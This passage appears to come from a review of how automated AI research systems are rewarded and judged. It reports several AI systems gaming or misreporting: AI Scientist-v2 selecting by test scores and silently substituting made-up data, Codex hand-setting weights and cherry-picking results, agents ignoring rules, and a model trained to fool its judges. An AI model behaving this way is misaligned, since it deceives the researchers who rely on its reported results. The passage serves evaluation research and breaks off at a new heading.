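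*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* makes the same point: "Belief change alone is not necessarily progress." Its system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses and marks whether each experiment supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. A language model uses these marks to update its beliefs and list unanswered questions. It then chooses the next hypothesis by its expected "epistemic gain", meaning better-founded beliefs or a promising new direction. The model judges this gain qualitatively rather than calculating an information gain. Before accepting a final answer, EpiCompass has the model check it against the whole tree.

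With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EpiCompass found the correct form of 60.9% of the laws on NewtonBench, compared with 46.6% for a plain agent. On the enzyme problems, its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 64.2%. Without belief updates, EpiCompass's results fell to 57.7% and 67.9%, so tracking beliefs seems to help when the goal is to find the right law.

An analysis of 243 attempts on NewtonBench suggests why. The plain agent kept a belief despite recognising evidence against it in 15.7% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data did not support were harder to prevent, falling only from 25.1% of attempts to 19.8%.

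## Rewards read from plots and logs

AutoDiscovery's reward depends on a language model interpreting the result of a statistical test, and that result may be only a few lines long. A training run produces much more output, including thousands of measurements, several plots and a log in which most warnings are harmless. An experiment with this much output can look like a breakthrough for ordinary reasons.

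### A sudden drop in the loss

Suppose a system is training a small network to do arithmetic. It plots the loss on a validation set, which contains problems it keeps out of training. For 6,000 steps the loss stays near 2.3. Then the run crashes and restarts, and the next point on the plot is at 0.4. The log contains a new warning: "split file not found, creating a new one". The split file lists which problems are for training and which are for validation.

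The drop could be real. Networks sometimes improve abruptly after a long plateau, and the warning is harmless if the program recreated the same split. The drop could also come from a data leak. If the new split differs from the old one, the validation set now includes problems the network trained on before the crash, and the low loss may only mean that it has memorised them. Or the plotting script could have used the training loss by mistake after the restart.

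The curve looks the same in each case, so a closer look at it won't help. Two quick checks that would help are loading the saved network to recompute its loss on the current validation set, and measuring its loss on newly written arithmetic problems.

| Explanation | Recomputed validation loss | Loss on new problems | Suitable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Low | Low | 0.9 |
| Data leak | Low | High | 0 |
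| Plotting error | High | High | 0.1 |

The rewards are invented. A run with a plotting error still deserves credit for whatever it really achieved, which is 0.1 here.

Suppose the system assigns a 20% chance to a real improvement, 50% to a leak and 30% to a plotting error. The expected reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21, whereas a judge that goes by the curve would give 0.9. But if another research direction reliably yields 0.3, the system will switch to it and miss the discovery if there was one. If it runs the checks first, it can stay when the drop is real and switch when it isn't. This averages 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 per experiment, assuming follow-up experiments have the same reward as the first. The checks are well worth doing because they take minutes, while the run took hours.

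### The AI Scientist-v2's tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such judgements without a person. Given a broad topic in machine learning, the system proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with newer language models.

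The system arranges its experiments in a tree, with one experiment per node. For each node, a language model writes a plan and code. The system runs the code for up to an hour and saves the losses and other measurements to files, and a second script plots them. GPT-4o, used as a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), then inspects the plots. If the code crashes or GPT-4o finds a fault, such as a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system marks the node as "buggy" and may try to repair it later. It can build further experiments on any node that passes.

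The system first gets a prototype running, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The 2025 version allows 21 nodes in the first of these four stages and 12 in each of the others. At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node.

In bandit terms, the actions are the nodes that the system could extend, and the context is the tree so far. The language model compares the candidate nodes directly, using their performance measurements, how the loss changed during training, and the quality of the plots, so a node needs no numerical reward. Each node also stores its plan, running time, error messages, and written comments on its code and figures. According to a walk-through of the code by the blog codepointer, *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*,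 the prompt includes an instruction not to trust the validation loss too much, because nodes may differ in their objectives or training details. For example, a model with a loss of 0.4 under one formula can be worse than a model with a loss of 2.3 under another.

The system explores by extending several nodes at once and by returning to buggy nodes with a preset probability, not by giving neglected options a bonus as UCB1 does. At the end of each stage, it repeats the winning experiment with new random seeds. These repeats show how much the winner's results vary, but they come too late to help a better experiment that lost through bad luck.

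The same "buggy" label also applies to very different faults. A sound experiment goes back for repair if its plot has an unlabelled axis. The arithmetic run could still pass with a leak, because its plot may be clear.

### A leak in an accepted paper

One of three papers that the system submitted to a workshop received high enough scores for acceptance. It tested whether a training method helps networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, using made-up arithmetic expressions, and reported that the method did not help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, which the plots could not have shown. The overlap makes the test a poor measure of how well a network handles new expressions, which was the subject of the paper.

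The figures had other problems. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss. Another figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming a second type, which contradicted the paper's claims. These errors remained even though the vision-language model had compared the figures with their captions and with the text that mentioned them during writing.

One network in the paper also reached 100% accuracy, which looks suspicious given the 57% overlap. But further tests by Yamada and colleagues suggested that it did so mainly because the task was easy, since accuracy dropped considerably on harder tasks. As with the sudden drop in the loss, explaining the result took another experiment.

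### Choosing with the test scores in view

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested which numbers affect the choice of the best experiment. They ran The AI Scientist-v2 and a similar research system, Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented, which was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. The task was unlikely to have appeared in language models' training data.

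For each system, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each project. In the control condition, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and the system's own selector picked a winner ten times per project. In the other condition, they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

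| Rank in training and validation | AI Scientist-v2, control | AI Scientist-v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen about the same way in both conditions. But The AI Scientist-v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation performance almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory, which scores each candidate separately, shifted in the same direction but less.

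This is selection after the fact, because the system sees the test results before deciding which experiment to report. A test score is a fair estimate of performance on new data only if it played no part in choosing the method. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the system measures each on 1,000 test examples with independent errors. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the best of the five scores averages 71.7%. With 57 methods, one for every node the 2025 version allows, the best score averages 73.3%. Reporting only that score would then overstate accuracy by more than 3 points on average. If the system chooses by validation score instead, the chosen method's test score still averages 70%.

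Lu and colleagues report that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers when the search included more experiments. More experiments may well improve a paper, but they also create more chances for a lucky test score, and a reviewer who reads only the finished paper can't easily tell a real improvement from a lucky result.

In the test by Luo and colleagues, ten choices on the same project are not independent, so the evidence is closer to 20 cases than to 200, although the shift for The AI Scientist-v2 is too large for this to matter much. In the reversed records, a method does badly in training and validation but very well on the test set. A careful researcher would look for a bug, but the selector could only pick a winner. The experiment therefore shows that the selectors use test scores, but not how often this leads to a wrong choice in ordinary projects, where the scores mostly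 agree. The program can prevent the selector from using test scores by keeping them in a file that the selector cannot read until the choice is final.

### Scores above the possible maximum

Luo and colleagues also looked for data leaks by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No legitimate method can reliably score above 80% or 70%, respectively, on such a test, so a higher score means something has gone wrong. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%.

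The system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and the final papers sometimes omitted this. It had not looked at the test labels. Luo and colleagues think the system's internal feedback favours quick ways to reach a high score. A judge that read only the accuracy in the log would have given these runs a high reward. In real research, nobody knows the highest possible score, but a surprisingly good result is still a reason to check which data the program loaded.

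A system can also raise its scores by choosing an easy test before its first run. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2 a choice of 20 benchmarks at five levels of difficulty, without saying which were hard. When they included the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when they left those scores out.

### Finding faults in the logs

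Luo and colleagues tested whether an outside check could catch such problems by giving finished projects to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four faults, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model read either the final paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
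| Data leak | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Average | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the papers alone were nearly useless for this purpose. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Inside a research loop, a judge that sees only a written summary of an experiment will probably miss the same faults. The comparison doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the model received both.

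Luo and colleagues added data leaks and misused metrics by hand because the two systems rarely or never produced these faults on their own. For leaks, they changed the code and adjusted the logs to match. Real leaks may be harder to find than the ones they inserted.

False alarms are also common. With the logs and code, the model found 83% of the leaks but reported a leak in 22% of the sound projects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 experiments have a leak. The model would flag 83 of them and 198 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. That is good enough for deciding which results to check first, but a system that gave every flagged experiment a reward of zero would deny credit to many sound ones.

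### Comparing plots with known science

The figure check in The AI Scientist-v2 mostly tests whether a plot is clear and matches its description. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, by Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, describes a system that also judges plots against current science. GPT-4o writes a new rubric for each plot, including what the curve should look like, and the judge does not see the code.

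In one example, the system had to plot temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. According to the rubric, the first peak should be near 220 on the horizontal axis, which represents angular scale, and about 5,600 high. The plotted peak was near 900 and far too high. Another agent read the code and found that the program had applied the same scaling factor twice, and the corrected plot passed.

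This works well when theory predicts the curve in detail. In new research, a departure from the prediction could be an error or the main finding, so someone has to choose in advance between two modes. In correction mode, the system sends an unexpected plot back for repair. In discovery mode, it runs three to five follow-up experiments to explain the unexpected feature. If the network in the arithmetic example had really improved, the system in correction mode might have treated the improvement as an error and tried to remove it.

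Gandhi and colleagues tested discovery mode on ten tasks they wrote, using data they generated. Each task gives the system a standard hypothesis and a dataset from a different model. For example, the hypothesis may be that a spectral line, a peak in the light from a gas, has a single bell shape, while the data come from a line with a dip in the middle. A run succeeded if the system found the feature that distinguished the true model from the hypothesis. Each version of the system ran once per task.

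| Version | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Coding agents without feedback | 0.2–0.3 |
| Feedback from text only | 0.4–0.5 |
| Feedback from plots | 0.7–0.8 |

Comparing the first and last rows overstates the benefit of looking at plots, because the coding agents alone got no feedback. The fairest comparison is with the same workflow and a judge that read printed statistics, which solved five tasks. With plots, the workflow solved those five plus two more when GPT-4o was the judge and three more when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. With ten tasks and single runs, gains of this size could be luck, but they are plausible because a fit can have reasonable averages and still miss a dip that is obvious in a plot.

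The standard hypothesis was wrong in all ten tasks, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would reject a correct hypothesis because of a pattern that is only noise. Such errors would be a serious weakness in a judge that rewards discoveries.

No version solved the task that most resembled a data-handling mistake either. Its instructions described the file as temperature measurements of the microwave background, but the file contained polarisation measurements. More generally, a figure check can't detect a fault that leaves a plausible curve, as a data leak or plotting only the best of 50 attempts can.

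### How accurately models read figures

All of these checks assume that the model reads the plot correctly. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints, such as how tall a particular bar is. The answers were calculated from data the preprints' authors published.

| Model | Within 5% of the true value | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
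| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of 16 models. It is accurate enough to detect a fall in loss from 2.3 to 0.4, but many useful improvements are much smaller. A fall from 2.31 to 2.28 is a 1.3% change, so a 2% reading error could hide or reverse it. The questions also tended to use large, uncrowded marks, and real plots are often harder to read. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) notes that models may correctly identify the axes and overall trend of a dense plot but still invent or omit data points.

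Some of the errors were systematic, so asking the same model again would not remove them. Eight of the 16 models read a bar with a value of 4.99 as exactly 4, the last label on the axis, even though the bar clearly extended past that label. Models also had trouble with values between the labels of a logarithmic axis, where a small error in position becomes a large error in the value.

A research system can often avoid the problem because it has the numbers it plotted. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent 500 questions with either the figures or the source tables. It answered 90.0% correctly from the figures, at $0.41 per question, and 97.4% from the tables, at $0.11. When it had both, it opened a figure for only 20 of the questions. The AI Scientist-v2 saves its measurements to files, so a judge could take exact values from those files and use the plots to look for unexpected shapes.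 Plots seemed to help with this in the tasks by Gandhi and colleagues.

Having both the figure and its data also makes it possible to compare them. While preparing their questions, Zhang and colleagues found eight published figures that apparently disagreed with their source data. This check would catch the plotting error in the arithmetic example but miss the leak, because a leaked loss is the same in the file and in the figure.

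A judge should also recognise when a figure doesn't contain the answer. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred a label in each of 228 figures so that nobody could work out what it said, then asked models about it. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases and admitted uncertainty in 8%, sometimes doing both. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%. The two models scored almost the same on describing clear figures (91.6 and 90.2 out of 100), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

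Oamen and colleagues also added false claims to the captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image rather than the caption for 89% of these claims, while the much weaker Phi-4 Multimodal did so for 5%. An automated research system usually writes its own captions, so if the judge relies on them, an overstated caption can lead to a reward that the plot does not support.

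## Rubric scores and expert verdicts on whole studies

A study can fail even when all of its plots are correct. The experiment may not test the claim, the baseline may be too weak, or the question may not matter. A reward for a whole study has to cover all of these problems in one score, which can come from an LLM judge with a rubric or from human experts. Both kinds of judge are easiest to test on replications, where a published result already exists.

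### A rubric for each missing figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed, along with that figure's caption. It has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure by running the experiment, or a faithful smaller version if the original was too large.

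To produce the reward, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric for the task. It doesn't see the original figure, so the rubric focuses on the paper's claim instead of axis ranges and exact values. The rubric covers how closely the new figure matches the paper's, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its budget, and whether the agent was honest. It also describes what kind of work would score 0, 0.5 or 1.

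One rubric is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, neural networks with a built-in memory. The paper claims that extra "peephole" connections help an LSTM learn precise timing. For the implementation, an agent gets 0 if it trains only one kind of network and about 0.5 if it leaves out part of the peephole connections. It gets 1 if it builds both kinds and compares them at several time intervals, even with fewer repeats than in the paper.

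A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to examine the code, the logs, the new figure and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each part of the rubric from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average. The agent that did the work never sees the rubric, so it can't easily tailor its work to the criteria.

### How consistent the judge was

Falck and colleagues measured the rubric judge's noise by having it score 128 attempts eight times each. They compared this judge with a second one that used the same model but one fixed prompt for every task. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge removed about as much noise as averaging eight from the fixed-prompt judge.

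They also asked 19 people, all with a doctorate or working towards one, to rank six attempts at the same figure. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last column shows the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, which is (1 + τ)/2.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
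| Fixed-prompt judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Fixed-prompt judge with a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge is far more consistent than people, but this only shows that its scores have little noise. Its agreement with people is modest and hardly better than the fixed-prompt judge's. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.11).

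The test was hard because Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the judges disagreed strongly. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. People agreed with one another on only about 65% of pairs, which limits how well any judge could match them.

### Training Faraday on the reward

Falck and colleagues used this reward to train Faraday, a research agent built from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Faraday plans the experiments and leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In each training step, Faraday tries ten tasks eight times each. The training method, a variant of GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven and makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the judge overrates all eight attempts by the same amount, the error cancels, as it does in a bandit, but if it overrates one style of work, Faraday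 learns to work in that style.

Late in training, attempts averaged about 50 turns, and one reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which turns were good. In the later stages, the judge therefore also divided the credit among the turns. When Falck and colleagues removed this step, training collapsed after about 50 training steps.

On the 68 science tasks it had not trained on, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same small model with the same coding tool had done worse than either, so training on the reward clearly helped. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times based on the judge's feedback barely improved its performance.

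In one attempt to reproduce a figure from the LSTM paper, the network at first failed to learn. Codex tried to set the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. When Codex worked without Faraday, it steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a moment in training that showed the desired result.

However, the judge that trained Faraday also graded it, so the scores may partly reflect the judge's preferences. As a check, Falck and colleagues had 11 people rank attempts by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. The comparison included only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. People put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. People often agree with the judge's clearest verdicts, but nobody has tested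 whether they would prefer Faraday's work on average.

### What the finished paper supplies

Replication is easier to judge than new research because the paper supplies the question, most of the method and the answer. The LSTM rubric can require a particular gap between two curves because the paper reports one, but nobody could write such a requirement in advance for an open question.

Even replication is hard to score when the published claim is false. A careful agent would find no effect, while a careless one might pick a lucky run that shows the effect and score higher for reproducing the claim. Falck and colleagues give credit in their rubrics for honestly reporting a discrepancy, and they mostly avoided the problem by choosing well-regarded papers. They expect to need better judges if they extend Replica to papers in general.

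Falck and colleagues also made 20 tasks from altered papers to test whether Faraday could go beyond replication. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Half of the 20 tasks changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. One altered claim was that a correction step in the training method Adam makes no difference. An honestly run experiment could well contradict such a claim, so a high score there is hard to interpret. Falck and colleagues point out that they never checked the judge's scores against human judgments on these tasks.

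### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a research question but no paper to copy. The questions came from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its earlier data. Each submission's authors wrote the question for the agent and later reviewed the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this setup a shadow evaluation.

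The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and a budget of $3,000 for the language model plus additional credit for GPUs. They could search the web and delegate work to other agents. They could also request reviews from outside AI reviewing tools and from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal inside the model could work after a few had failed. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

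The agents handled the engineering well, fixing their own computing problems and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five and didn't go back to look for another. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about why none of them worked instead of looking for a new one.

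They were also poor at managing their resources and following instructions. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one never used the paid review that Kirgis and colleagues had provided. Both initially acknowledged the rules on exploration time but later ignored them.

The separate copy of the model that reviewed the agents' work never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which was the wrong kind of change, so the reward was of little use even where it was accurate. One difficulty was that the reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

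The accuracy of the AI reviews is also unclear. Most gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection, and one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. DeepReviewer had also rated DeepScientist's papers higher than human experts did. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both papers. To distinguish an accurate reviewer from one that always rejects, they would need some agent-written papers that deserve acceptance.

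### The limits of two cases

Two papers are enough to show that these failures happen, but not how often. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and no human researcher tried the same task in six days for comparison. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result.

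Faults in the software around the model probably explain only part of the outcome, because Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same problems when they repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent mismanaged its budget differently. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Stronger models have come out since, so the verdict may already be out of date.

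Several members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that these views could have influenced the design and interpretation, and proposes including researchers with opposing views in the core team next time. They have published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their reading of what went wrong.

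### Nineteen claimed discoveries

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations graded finished papers, while Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CODESCIENTIST*, also checked the code and repeated the experiments. Their system, CodeScientist, combines ideas from published papers with pieces of working code, then writes and runs experiments on AI agents in simulated environments. A researcher chose 50 of about 2,000 ideas and added short comments. The system then tried each idea five times, at an average cost of $4.23 per attempt.

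CodeScientist flagged 19 ideas as discoveries because at least one of five attempts at each had given an interesting result. Under this rule, more attempts make an idea more likely to pass by chance. If an idea with no real effect looks interesting in 5% of attempts, it will look interesting at least once in five attempts 23% of the time.

Three outside researchers read the papers that the system wrote about the 19 ideas. The majority judged 13 of them to be at least minimally sound and new. One of Jansen's team then read the code and logs and reran the experiments with more samples, and seven of the 13 failed:

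- Three effects disappeared with more samples.
- One paper reported that an agent did better when it checked its network of facts before using it. According to the code, neither version of the agent used the network at all, and both picked their actions at random.
- The other three had weaknesses such as a test or a baseline that was too simple.

That left six. If the outside reviewers' verdict had been the system's reward, more than half of the rewards would have gone to faulty results. Even among the eight papers that all three reviewers had approved as both sound and new, four failed the closer check.

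The final check depended on one person from the team that built the system. Jansen and colleagues call the six results "candidate discoveries" and describe them as incremental. They also found that having people choose the ideas mattered. In a pilot without that step, only two of 100 ideas led to a result that passed their internal review.

This kind of check requires the code and the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or records.

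### Planted faults

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can do the closer check on the work of deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with sources. A language model takes a record of an agent's work or its final report and plants one fault, such as a misreading of a search result, leaving the rest unchanged. Two people checked each of the 472 pairs of original and faulty versions. A judge succeeds if it scores the original higher than the faulty version.

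| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in tool use | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Equal scores count as failures, so a judge that gives everything an 8 would get 0%. A result below 50% therefore isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Still, if the reward stays the same when the work gets worse, an agent has no reason to avoid the fault. No judge was best at everything. Judging single steps or passages worked better than scoring the whole record, especially for structural faults that span several stages.

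### Novelty according to judges and experts

Novelty is less definite than a fault and is partly a matter of opinion. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compares research questions written by language models with questions taken from real papers. LLM judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and strongly favoured them in direct comparisons with the papers' questions. Experts in the field preferred the papers' questions, which they found broader and less obvious.

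When asked how narrow a question was and how closely it followed its source material, the judges gave answers that agreed well with the experts' view of which questions were obvious. The judges could apparently recognise this weakness but did not count it when asked about novelty in general. A system rewarded on the general question would learn to propose small variations on the papers it had read.

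### Training a model to convince its judge

An agent that trains against a judge can also learn to make bad work look good. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each problem and judged them itself without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The training did not use the check against the known solutions.

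Zhou also kept the model from reasoning at length, so that it would make many mistakes. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones in a control run, the judge's scores did not inflate, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. They were neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They also fooled other judges, which had played no part in the training:

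| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three model families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

How far the judge's pass rate can exceed the truth depends on how often the model is wrong. Let a be the share of correct answers, T the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is aT + (1 − a)F, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

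(1 − a)F − a(1 − T) ≤ 1 − a

At 20% accuracy the gap can be at most 0.80, and in this experiment it reached 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and it reached 0.09. Research probably offers more room for this kind of gaming than school mathematics does, because most new ideas fail. For example, only about 2% of DeepScientist's tests succeeded.

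### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found one defence that worked well, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to solve the problem itself but was also shown the model's answer.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried this defence on short programs. A search generated eight programs at a time, kept the two with the highest scores and built on them, up to a total of 96. The score combined the results of visible tests with the verdict of a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct.

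In one task, the program had to merge time intervals that overlap or touch. With the ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 programs in one search and 93 in another got a high score but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line, which merged intervals that do not touch, as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no program in either search got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

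In another task, reading durations from text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and making it answer first raised the number of overrated programs from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75. The defence therefore depends on the judge's own answer being right, which a laboratory can easily check by having the judge solve a few tasks with known solutions. A more expensive judge isn't always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, could solve the interval task reliably, and as an ordinary judge it overrated only four of 96 programs.

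The defence is not yet common. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations from eight widely used software toolkits, and none made the judge answer first. The defence would also be hard to apply to open-ended research. A judge could analyse the data before it reads the conclusions, but on a new question its analysis may be no better than the agent's.

### When an expert is worth the money

The simplest argument for LLM judges is that they cost less than experts. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 for each ranking of three or six attempts. Faraday's training used about 6,600 groups of eight attempts, so expert rankings at that price would have cost about £1 million. The LLM judge also takes only ten minutes, while the reviews in the shadow evaluations took days. A loop that picks a new experiment every hour would pick dozens more before an expert's verdict on the first one arrived.

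LLM judges do best on narrow questions. The judge with a rubric was less noisy than the one with a general prompt, the judges in *Time to REFLECT* found more faults when they looked at one passage at a time, and judges answered a question about narrowness better than one about novelty. The hardest task for them is judging a study's overall value, which is also what a research loop most needs from its reward.

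Experts are not a perfect standard either. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects 12 or 13 of the papers the other accepts, or about half. Good writing can also sway experts. Zhou cites earlier research in which people preferred convincing answers to correct ones, and models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters.

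The strongest reason to pay for experts is that they can tell which fault is fatal, as they did in the shadow evaluations. Their time is probably best spent on the few results that a system is about to build on, and they need to see the code and logs as well as the paper. Some faults can be found without anyone's judgement, by repeating the experiment. The three CodeScientist effects that disappeared with more samples had passed all three outside reviewers. The original attempts cost about $4 each, and even a rerun with ten times as many samples would probably have cost much less than one expert ranking. It therefore makes sense to repeat a surprising result before asking anyone how much it is worth.

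## Gaming a measured reward in Anthropic's automated alignment research

Agents can game a program that counts correct answers, though not with the persuasion that works on an LLM judge. Anthropic saw this in 2026 when it gave agents a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could train AI systems whose work they can't fully check, as they may eventually have to. To study this in advance, the researchers used a weak language model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. Ideally, the strong model uses its own knowledge to outperform the weak model instead of copying its mistakes.

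They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. With a baseline of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a result of 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. In the 2023 experiments, a GPT-4 model with a much weaker teacher typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions.

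PGR is a convenient reward because a program can calculate it from a list of predictions, but it magnifies small differences in accuracy. In the example, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to PGR. PGR can exceed 1, since perfect accuracy would give 2. A score well above 1 would be suspicious, but an agent that uses a shortcut for only some of its answers can stay below 1.

### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

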